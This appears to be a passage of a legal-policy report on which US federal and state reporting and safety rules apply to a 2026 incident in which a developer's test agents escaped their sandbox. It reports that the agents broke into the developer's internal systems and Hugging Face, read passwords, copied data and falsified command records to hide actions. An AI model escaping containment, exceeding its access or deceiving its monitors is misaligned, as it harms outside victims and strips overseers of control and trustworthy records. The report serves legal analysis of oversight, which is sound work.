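President Trump's **Executive Order 14409** of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for "covered frontier models", which the NSA designates using a classified test. Under the Federal Register text, a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

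This design is suited to the danger that people will misuse a model. The Center for American Progress, drawing on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, classes loss of control as a malfunction, separate from misuse. A model that is very useful to hackers may also be able to break out of a sandbox, so the NSA's test might identify the models that most need containing. But the order does not call for the developer to contain them. Its 30-day window is also counted back from a model's release. OpenAI said it never intended to release the research prototype that supplied most of the agents in July, so the window might never have started.

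A smaller part of the order, more relevant to the July events, directed agencies to form a clearinghouse by early July where companies and officials would voluntarily share software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The agents twice exploited flaws in the package service to break through it. A clearinghouse could help other users of the same software after such flaws are discovered, but it would not have required OpenAI to stop its tests.

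The order's statement on licensing applies only to the section on frontier models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) told clients that the order imposes no licensing or preclearance requirement. Yet a separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers, and ten days later Commerce used one of them to require Anthropic to obtain export licences. The two actions are legally consistent, but a developer deciding whether to decline early access might reasonably wonder how voluntary the framework is.

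**The summer review framework.** The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. On 4 August, officials went through the resulting framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Google, Meta and Nvidia also attended the meeting, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

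Secrecy about the NSA's test is easy to justify, since publishing it would help developers tune their models to it and might reveal what the agency can do. Keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify, because a small developer that was not invited cannot follow terms it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether a participant has broken them. A lawyer should therefore ask the client whether it has seen the framework and whether it signed anything.

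**CAISI agreements.** CAISI tests models under agreements with AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024, during the Biden administration. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI described its task as "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research" in a statement quoted in The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026).

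These tests can find real problems. In 2025 CAISI discovered two unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But CAISI was examining a product, and a pre-release model evaluation does not cover the network where the developer runs its own experiments. CAISI has no power to order changes, and a memorandum of understanding usually records the parties' intentions without giving either a right to sue. An agreement with an enforceable term on test security would be a contract, so the lawyer has reason to read the document itself.

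**NIST's work on agents.** NIST had been writing about agent security before the breach. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents working together. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure agents, and in February it began an initiative on agent standards. The October guidance on incident readiness is the most specific product so far. Federal agencies must apply NIST's catalogue to their own systems, and FedRAMP applies it to cloud companies that serve them, so new controls for agents could become binding on some developers through procurement. The controls would again cover only the systems that serve the government, not a separate research network.

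### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is the only federal instrument in which OpenAI has undertaken to stop its models from hacking. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it with the President, as did Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Mascellino. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among the signatories. The longest published quotations are in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company is to set up four layers:

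- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- an internal team that confirms the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

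The wording about hacking followed disclosures by three of the signatories. Besides the OpenAI and Meta incidents, Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without authorisation.

If OpenAI had been following the accord before the breach, the internal team might have been the most useful layer. Its job would have been to check that containment worked, so it would have had a reason to pursue the 27 June alert, after which on-call staff let the test run continue. The auditor would also have examined the safeguards, which METR's investigation did not cover.

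The accord is much less exact about how to do any of this. The quoted text does not define a hack, set a standard for audits, or require anyone to publish the results. The companies choose and pay their auditors. They also agreed to meet regularly to update standards as models improve, so they will write the standards their auditors judge them by. A developer might also claim that a benchmark run on a research prototype falls outside "training and deployment", but that reading seems strained, given what prompted the accord.

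Trump called the document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", while the President's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated it as the industry accepting responsibility. The signatories wrote that codifying the steps in law may make sense over time.

### Could a broken promise become a deception case?

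A voluntary promise can still mislead people, and the FTC has brought cases on that basis. Companies could choose whether to join the Privacy Shield, a 2016 arrangement for transferring personal data from the European Union to the United States, and those that joined publicly declared that they followed its principles. The FTC brought deception cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part or did not follow the principles. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had violated an earlier FTC order, including one that it had misrepresented its compliance with a voluntary advertising industry code.

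The phrase "morally binding" is therefore not a complete defence, because the FTC would be alleging that a company had told the public something untrue, not enforcing the accord itself. It could cite the companies' statements that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, and that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. A statement meant to give customers confidence probably matters to their choices.

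The result would depend heavily on which promise a company broke. The FTC would have a conventional case if a company announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when it had hired no auditor. The deadlines agreed on 3 December make such a false claim more realistic. One of them requires companies to hire external auditors by the end of the month, and a company that misses it may be tempted to say it complied. If the company admitted missing the deadline, its conduct would be harder to call deceptive.

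The FTC would find it even harder to bring a case over an escape that happened despite genuine controls. In security cases, it has generally looked for reasonable measures and accepted that breaches can happen without fault. A company with a working internal team, a real auditor and an active board committee could argue that it did what it promised and was unlucky. Read literally, however, a promise to "ensure" that models do not hack promises a result, so a single escape would break it.

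Section 5 covers acts in or affecting commerce, so the company's best defence may be that a pledge signed beside the President is political speech to the government rather than advertising. The Privacy Shield is a weaker precedent here because its members certified their compliance every year and accepted the FTC's jurisdiction when they joined, while the published quotations from the accord contain no such term. The defence would be much weaker if the company repeated the promise in sales material, a product page or a contract with a business customer. Its lawyer should review those texts before they go out, along with anything the company tells investors, because securities law separately prohibits misleading statements.

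Whether the FTC would bring such a case depends on politics as much as law. Its chairman co-leads the White House's new Super Intelligence Force with the director of national intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force has warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), and the FTC has the power to sue companies for deceiving their customers. But in December 2025 the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, citing the administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. The President has also presented the accord as a way for the industry to police itself.

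If the FTC won or settled, it could turn parts of the accord into binding duties for that one company. An order could require specific network controls and regular outside assessments, with civil penalties for each violation. Under *LabMD*, the FTC would have to specify those controls, so the order would have to be more precise than the accord.

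## Who must report an incident to the federal government

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no federal rule then in force appears to have required either company to report it to the government. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal rules on reporting cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies, but most cover a single industry such as banking or pipelines. The table lists the rules most likely to matter to an AI company or to the organisations its agents might break into, and shows how each applies to Hugging Face as the victim and OpenAI as the source.

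| Rule and who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Hugging Face as victim | OpenAI as source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA: critical infrastructure companies, once the final rule takes effect | A substantial cyber incident that the company experienced, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from payment | CISA | No duty in July; probably one under the proposed rule | No duty in July; under the proposed rule, possibly one for break-ins on its own network |
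| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05: public companies | An incident on the company's systems that it judges material | Four business days from that judgement | The SEC and the public | None, as a private company | None, as a private company |
| Defence contract clause: contractors | An incident affecting systems that hold protected defence information | 72 hours from discovery | Defense Department | None known | None known |
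| FTC Safeguards Rule: financial companies other than banks | Someone acquires unencrypted data on 500 or more consumers without authorisation | 30 days from discovery | FTC | None | None |
| HIPAA: health providers, insurers and their contractors | A breach of unsecured health information | 60 days from discovery, if it affects 500 or more people | Health department and the people affected | None known | None |
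| FTC health breach rule: health apps outside HIPAA | A breach of unsecured personal health records | 60 days from discovery, if it affects 500 or more people | FTC and the people affected | None known | None known |
| Federal information security law: civilian agencies | An incident on an agency's system | One hour from identification | CISA | None | None |

"None known" means the published facts don't suggest a duty, but a contract or a closer look at the data could change the answer.

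### CIRCIA and its unfinished rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes closest to a general federal duty to report. A covered entity must report a covered cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The government had long relied on voluntary reports from companies, and Congress acted after major attacks such as the one on the Colonial fuel pipeline, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

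Congress set those deadlines but left CISA to define the covered entities and incidents by regulation, and nobody has to meet them until that regulation takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 to finish it. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the rule was still under review on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

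The final rule has no announced effective date. A major federal rule generally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication, so even if this one were published in mid-December 2026, it would probably not apply to anyone before February 2027. The text may still change. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the White House review as a window for last-minute lobbying.

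Under the 2024 proposal, a company is a covered entity if it operates in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors and exceeds the government's size limit for a small business in its industry. A smaller company can also qualify by meeting a test specific to its sector. In the information technology sector, one test covers any company that knowingly supplies IT products or services to the federal government.

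OpenAI would almost certainly qualify on size, and it also sells to federal agencies. Hugging Face probably would too, depending on its revenue and industry category. CISA expected the proposal to cover more than 300,000 organisations, and Mascellino notes that many commenters asked for a narrower scope. If CISA drops the size test, the rule could cover OpenAI as a government supplier but not Hugging Face.

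The proposal treats a cyber incident as substantial, and therefore reportable, if it leads to any of the following:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or private information through a compromised cloud provider, data host or other supplier.

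Hugging Face's breach fits the first item, because the agents copied private data and altered a code repository. The company cut the agents off on 13 July. If it reasonably believed by then that the incident was substantial, its report would have been due on 16 July, the day it published its disclosure. Some of its customers could also have had to report under the fourth item. If the agents opened a covered company's private dataset, that company would have had its own incident to report, because the agents reached its data through a compromised host.

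### An agent loose on its developer's own network

CIRCIA covers incidents that a covered entity "experienced". OpenAI did not experience the attack on Hugging Face in any ordinary sense, because the systems that lost data were not its own. The rule would therefore not have required OpenAI to report the attack, regardless of what it knew.

But the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, which could create a duty to report. Responders discovered the takeover of its internal package service on 5 July. If that was a substantial loss of integrity, a report would have been due by 8 July, the day agents reached the public internet. OpenAI could have argued that the loss was not substantial because the service was a replaceable part of a test environment and responders rebuilt it quickly. Even a prompt report might have changed little, since CISA would have had no power under CIRCIA to stop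 the tests from resuming on 7 July.

OpenAI would have had more trouble disputing that it had to report the break-in of 19 July, when agents read passwords and keys in the company's research systems. That report would have been due around 22 July, a day after OpenAI's public announcement. The escape of 8 July would not have triggered a reporting deadline at the time, because nobody at OpenAI noticed it.

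CIRCIA covers only events that occur "without lawful authority". A developer could argue that its own agent cannot cause such an event on the developer's network, because the developer chose to run the agent there. But an employee with a company login can act without authority by going beyond what the employer allows, and an agent's position seems similar. Nobody at OpenAI had allowed the agents to take over the package service or read the company's secrets.

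The other argument relies on an exclusion for break-ins done in good faith at the specific request of a system's owner. Congress meant it for companies that hire security testers. OpenAI did ask for hacking, but only of the benchmark's target programs, so the exclusion probably would not apply to the rest of its network. CISA wrote its proposal two years before the breach, and the final rule could settle both points.

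CISA might still have learned from a report about OpenAI's own network that a developer's agents were attacking real systems. The proposal calls for a description of the incident, the vulnerabilities that the intruder exploited and what the company knows about who was responsible. OpenAI would have had to report only to CISA, so Hugging Face might have learned nothing from the report.

CISA's current reporting form, released on 9 November, includes a question about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, according to Mascellino. A developer whose agent escaped could reasonably answer that the incident involved both hacking techniques and an insider threat, which also suggests how new this kind of incident is.

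CIRCIA's enforcement is fairly mild. If CISA believes a company has failed to report, it can request the information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. A company that ignores the court can be punished for contempt.

### Public companies

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, requires a public company to disclose any cybersecurity incident that it experiences and judges to be material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it, and must file within four business days of deciding that it is. The Attorney General can allow a later filing for national security or public safety. Of the federal duties in the table,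 this one is the most useful to outsiders, because anyone can read the filing.

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had to file a Form 8-K in July. Hugging Face is private. In June, OpenAI had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the SEC for a stock market listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but a confidential draft does not start the duty to file Form 8-K. OpenAI was still unlisted in late October, and Primack expected Anthropic to go public first (*Anthropic files for its IPO*, 2026).

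Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft had long been public. Among the leading US developers, OpenAI is now the main one outside the rule.

If OpenAI had been a public company, the attack on Hugging Face alone probably would not have triggered Item 1.05. An attack launched from a company's information systems may count as an unauthorised occurrence "conducted through" them, but the SEC's definition also requires the occurrence to jeopardise the company's own systems or the information on them. The break-ins on OpenAI's network meet that condition, and the definition treats a series of related occurrences as one incident. OpenAI would then have had to consider lawsuits, investigations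 and damage to its reputation when judging whether the incident was material, and the attack on Hugging Face made all of these more likely.

Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A breach that threatens a small victim's survival may be a minor expense for a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta was already publicly traded when it admitted that its models had hacked real systems during testing, and it could plausibly have concluded that investors would not care much.

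A company preparing to sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the document is misleading. OpenAI will therefore probably have to discuss its agents' break-ins before it goes public, but the schedule of the share sale will determine when.

### Government contractors and agencies

A standard Defense Department contract clause requires a contractor to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it if it affects a system that holds protected defense information. The requirement also covers incidents that affect the contractor's ability to provide support the department has designated as operationally critical. The clause's definition of an incident includes potentially adverse effects, so a contractor may have to report before it has confirmed any loss.

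OpenAI works for the department, but the clause would have mattered in July only if the agents had reached a system holding such information. OpenAI has not reported that they did. The passwords the agents read on 19 July still need checking, since one may open a system the agents never entered.

Other federal contractors may soon have a similar duty. Regulations proposed in June 2026 would require them to report unauthorised access to controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive government data, within 72 hours of discovery. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that lawyers think the final version could arrive as early as the end of 2026. An earlier draft allowed only eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. The Aerospace Industries Association has asked for 30 days, and the US Chamber of Commerce objects that contractors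 would have to report to separate contacts at each agency.

Contractors that break these rules could also face penalties under the False Claims Act, according to the experts Starks interviewed. But an agent that escaped from a research network and attacked a private company would not trigger the new duty unless the network or the company held government data.

Federal agencies have the shortest deadline. A civilian agency must notify CISA within one hour after its security staff identify a compromise of its systems. If OpenAI's agents compromised systems when they accessed the Census Bureau and the SEC, each agency had one hour to notify CISA after identifying the compromise. The rule did not require OpenAI to warn the agencies, and it did not require an agency to report anything if it had not noticed the agents.

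### Personal data

The FTC's Safeguards Rule applies to financial companies other than banks, such as mortgage lenders and tax preparers. Since May 2024, these companies have had to notify the FTC when someone acquires unencrypted information on at least 500 consumers without authorisation. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI is ordinarily such a company, and the data the agents are known to have taken was mainly benchmark datasets, credentials and code.

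Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), hospitals, insurers and their contractors must report breaches of unsecured health information. A separate FTC rule covers health apps and similar services outside HIPAA, and it may matter more to AI developers as they build health products. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a health version of ChatGPT that lets users connect their medical records. If an agent read those records on OpenAI's own servers, the company might have to notify both the users and the FTC.

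A victim's duty to report achieves little if the victim doesn't know about the intrusion, as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal in June shows. If an agent had entered a similar portal run by an American health insurer, the insurer's 60 days to report would have started when it discovered the breach, or when it would have discovered it with reasonable diligence. An insurer that heard from OpenAI only in September, as the Australian government did, could have been unaware of the breach all summer without violating its reporting duty, and HIPAA would not have required OpenAI to tell it sooner.

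Once CIRCIA takes effect, a large hospital that suffers a breach may have to meet CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting deadline as well as HIPAA's much longer one. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) advises health organisations to plan for the two together. If an AI agent caused the breach, neither deadline would apply to a developer of that agent whose own systems and data were unharmed.

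### Victims, sources and near misses

Federal reporting duties fall on the organisation whose systems or data an intruder reached. A few require a service provider to report its own incident to its customers. For example, a billing company that works for a hospital must tell the hospital about a breach of patient data, and a company that provides services to a bank must warn the bank of a serious outage. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so even a rule of this kind would have required Hugging Face to report to OpenAI, rather than the other way around.

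Lawmakers had good reason to make the victim responsible for reporting. Breaches usually come from criminals or foreign governments, which won't report themselves to CISA, so the victim is the only party lawmakers can expect to cooperate. An AI developer whose agents escape is different because it is identifiable, has lawyers and a reputation to protect, and holds the best records of what happened. In July, the evidence that identified the attacker was on OpenAI's network.

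The duties also generally begin only after harm has occurred. CIRCIA expressly excludes an event that "imminently, but not actually" endangers a system, which roughly describes a near miss. It would not require a report if an agent found a way out of its sandbox and stopped there. The defence clause also covers potential harm, but only to systems and work within its scope. Even if CIRCIA had been in force, federal law would therefore not have required OpenAI to report several of the warnings its staff saw in May and June, although these were probably the most useful information for preventing the July breach.

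State laws on frontier AI require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but their definitions are narrow in other ways.

A developer does not commit a federal crime merely by staying silent. Misprision is the crime of knowing about a felony and concealing it, and courts require an act of concealment as well as a failure to report. In 2016, while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach at Uber, hackers stole data on about 57 million of its users and drivers. Joe Sullivan, then Uber's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and have them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of misprision and of obstructing the FTC's investigation, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025. A lawyer can therefore advise a developer that it has no duty to report, but should not let it alter logs or mislead an agency that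 is already asking questions.

### The White House framework

Axios' *Scoop* reported in September that the voluntary framework the White House showed to AI companies in August 2026 has no process for companies to publicly disclose real-world incidents that their models cause before release. The July breach was such an incident. Companies had sent edits on an earlier draft, but the White House did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the final document, and some of them have since been relying on memory.

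The finding comes from unnamed sources and concerns public reporting, so the framework could still contain a confidential channel to the government, though none has come to light. A White House official told Axios only that work with industry on implementation was continuing. The sources also said that companies still did not know how to engage with the government before releasing a model, or exactly which models were covered.

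Axios adds that Congress has not defined an AI incident or decided how companies should report one, who should investigate it or how long that should take. Even a voluntary framework could have supplied those definitions, so that developers used the same terms and outsiders could compare their disclosures. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, already requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

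### Sharing information voluntarily

Much of what the government and other companies learn about cyber threats comes from voluntary sharing. NIST's May 2026 workshop slides describe this sharing as an ongoing, multidirectional exchange meant to help everyone learn, unlike a one-way report to an authority. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, runs channels for members to share details of vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum is not involved in mandatory reporting.

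The slides also warn against designing such exchanges in a way that accidentally triggers reporting duties, because companies might then stop taking part. They advise against deadlines too short for proper analysis, and OpenAI's experience gives some support to that advice. When its monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, the company did not yet know that its agents had also attacked Hugging Face, so a report written that day would have left out the most important fact. A rule can address this problem by requiring updates, as CIRCIA does.

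The main federal protection for voluntary sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It is often called CISA 2015, although it is separate from the agency CISA. The act lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government and with one another despite other laws that might forbid it. An indicator is information needed to identify a threat, such as an attacker's commands, a technique for defeating a security control or a flaw in software. A company that follows the act's procedures gains several protections:

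- nobody can successfully sue it for having shared the information;
- companies that share with one another to counter threats do not break antitrust law by doing so;
- the company does not give up legal privilege or trade secret protection by sharing with the government;
- the government cannot release the information under freedom of information laws or use it to regulate the company's lawful activities.

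In return, the company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

These protections would have covered much of the technical information that OpenAI had in July. OpenAI could have sent Hugging Face the agents' commands and network addresses, and told JFrog about the flaws in JFrog's software, without fear of a lawsuit over the sharing itself. The definition of an indicator does not appear to exclude threats from a company's own agents.

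The act would not have protected OpenAI from a claim over the break-in. It probably would not have covered an account of who restarted the tests and what they knew either, because nobody needs that information to recognise an attack. It also lets the government use shared indicators to prosecute certain crimes, including hacking. A lawyer may therefore be happy to release a list of network addresses but much less willing to release a candid history of the incident. The act states that it creates no duty to share.

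Companies can also seek protection under CISA's Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program, which Mascellino says can keep voluntary submissions from public disclosure. The program covers only information about the security of critical infrastructure, so a developer would need to explain why its research network or its agents' target qualifies.

The 2015 act was still in force in early December 2026, but Congress had extended it only until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Three dozen business groups were asking Congress to renew it for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would keep the government open until 19 March 2027 and briefly extend the act. The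 act has already lapsed a handful of times in two years, largely because of Republican opposition led by Senator Rand Paul (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

If the act lapses again, its protections will still cover information that companies shared while it was in force, but not information they share during the lapse. A developer that discovers an escaped agent during a lapse can still warn the victim, but it would have to rely on contracts and other laws for protection. Waiting for its lawyer to check those could delay the warning.

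## Duties under state law and the EU AI Act

Federal law gave OpenAI no clear duty to report the Hugging Face breach. States have passed three laws for frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. Only SB 53 was in force in July 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin (2025).

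New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), two days before OpenAI's agents reached the internet. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. They copy most of their wording from California's law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national compliance standard.

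### Who must comply

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, which OpenAI did. The table compares the main duties. Its sources are the copy of the Californian text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

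| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework (large developers) | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from concluding that one occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
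| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

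If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, each law gives the developer only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalties in the table apply only to large ones. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and in California only the attorney general can recover the penalty. Hugging Face would therefore have to rely on other laws to recover its losses.

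The laws differ in geographic reach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, while SB 53 has no such limit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. That interpretation works for a public model but is less convincing for an unreleased one under New York's act, because a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to a third party. If OpenAI built and ran its research prototype entirely outside New York, the RAISE Act might not cover that model's part in a 2027 repeat of the July breach.

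### What the safety frameworks must contain

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten topics, two of which concern containment. One is how the company secures the weights of unreleased models against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The other is how it manages risk from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. California and Illinois require the framework to describe the company's approach to each topic, while New York requires a detailed account of how the company handles it.

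Neither topic sets a rule about sandboxes. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier draft of SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. The weights topic mainly concerns theft, and OpenAI has not reported that its agents took any weights with them in July.

But California's attorney general can seek a penalty simply because a large developer did not follow its own framework, whereas the FTC would have to show that a broken promise misled consumers. The attorney general could compare the July tests with whatever OpenAI promised in its framework about running models internally with the cyber filters off. A case on these grounds may be stronger than one about failure to report. However, companies write their own frameworks, so a cautious one can keep its promises vague. OpenAI could also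 argue that its framework covers only catastrophic risk and that a benchmark run posed no such risk.

Someone outside the company also has to find out that it departed from the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 that was in an earlier version of SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that New York also dropped audits, as well as whistleblower protections.

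Illinois kept its audit requirement, and from 2028 a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of what the developer has published and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. These requirements go further than METR's investigation at OpenAI. However, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act and its own framework, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass.

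SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. OpenAI's agents had been escaping since May, so a summary sent at the end of June might have given the office an early warning. However, the law does not specify a minimum assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty of this kind gives companies a reason to assess less rigorously, or not at all.

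### Was the breach a critical safety incident?

The three laws define a critical safety incident identically. It is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

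A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

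The breach injured nobody, which rules out the categories on weights and loss of control, although OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents. The category on materialised risk does not apply because Hugging Face's known losses are very unlikely to approach the $1 billion threshold. Stolen data could count towards that threshold, since property includes intangible property, but the laws exclude any fall in the value of a company's shares.

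Arnold and Llerena reach the same result on these three categories and treat the one on deception as the only one that might apply. They argue that the breach may meet some of its conditions, but that it is far from clear that it meets them all. They wrote in July, before OpenAI and METR described the agents' transcripts, and this later evidence changes part of the analysis.

Deception of the developer now looks easier to prove. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and Arnold and Llerena acknowledged that the agents might only have been using every available means to solve the task. METR later found falsified command records, which suggest that some agents did try to hide their actions. OpenAI maintains that its monitoring logs were unaffected. But the statute covers a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" monitoring, which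 can be read as describing an aim, so a failed attempt may be enough.

A stronger defence is that the agents escaped through a software flaw, which defeated OpenAI's controls without necessarily deceiving anyone, and that their use of stolen credentials deceived Hugging Face, which was not the developer. The falsified records were small tests. A prosecutor would have to connect the deception of OpenAI with the escape, or treat the falsified records as a separate incident.

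The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI, because "this behavior" in the statute most naturally means deceiving the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. OpenAI could reply that getting round security controls is what hackers do. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably does not apply because the test did not contemplate an attack on a real company. The agents' instructions, which ruled out other routes, also support this conclusion.

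Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that an incident with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass harm. A court would probably agree, but the point is contestable. The condition concerns risk, so it can be met without a large loss. The agents engaged in two of the listed kinds of conduct, an unsupervised cyberattack and evading the developer's control. They also altered a private code repository at a company whose platform many other businesses rely on. The attorney general could argue that a few different choices by the agents would have spread the damage to those businesses.

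But the wording also requires the model to have used deception "in a manner" that demonstrates the increased risk, so the deception itself has to show it. A handful of falsified command records may not do so, even if the agents' takeover of dozens of servers demonstrates a serious danger.

OpenAI probably had no duty to report under SB 53, though the case for one is stronger than it was in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says the breach triggered no disclosure rule, but the text of SB 53 is less clear than that. A lawyer advising OpenAI would have had to weigh the risk of a penalty of up to $1 million against having to explain on the reporting form why the company's own incident qualifies. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

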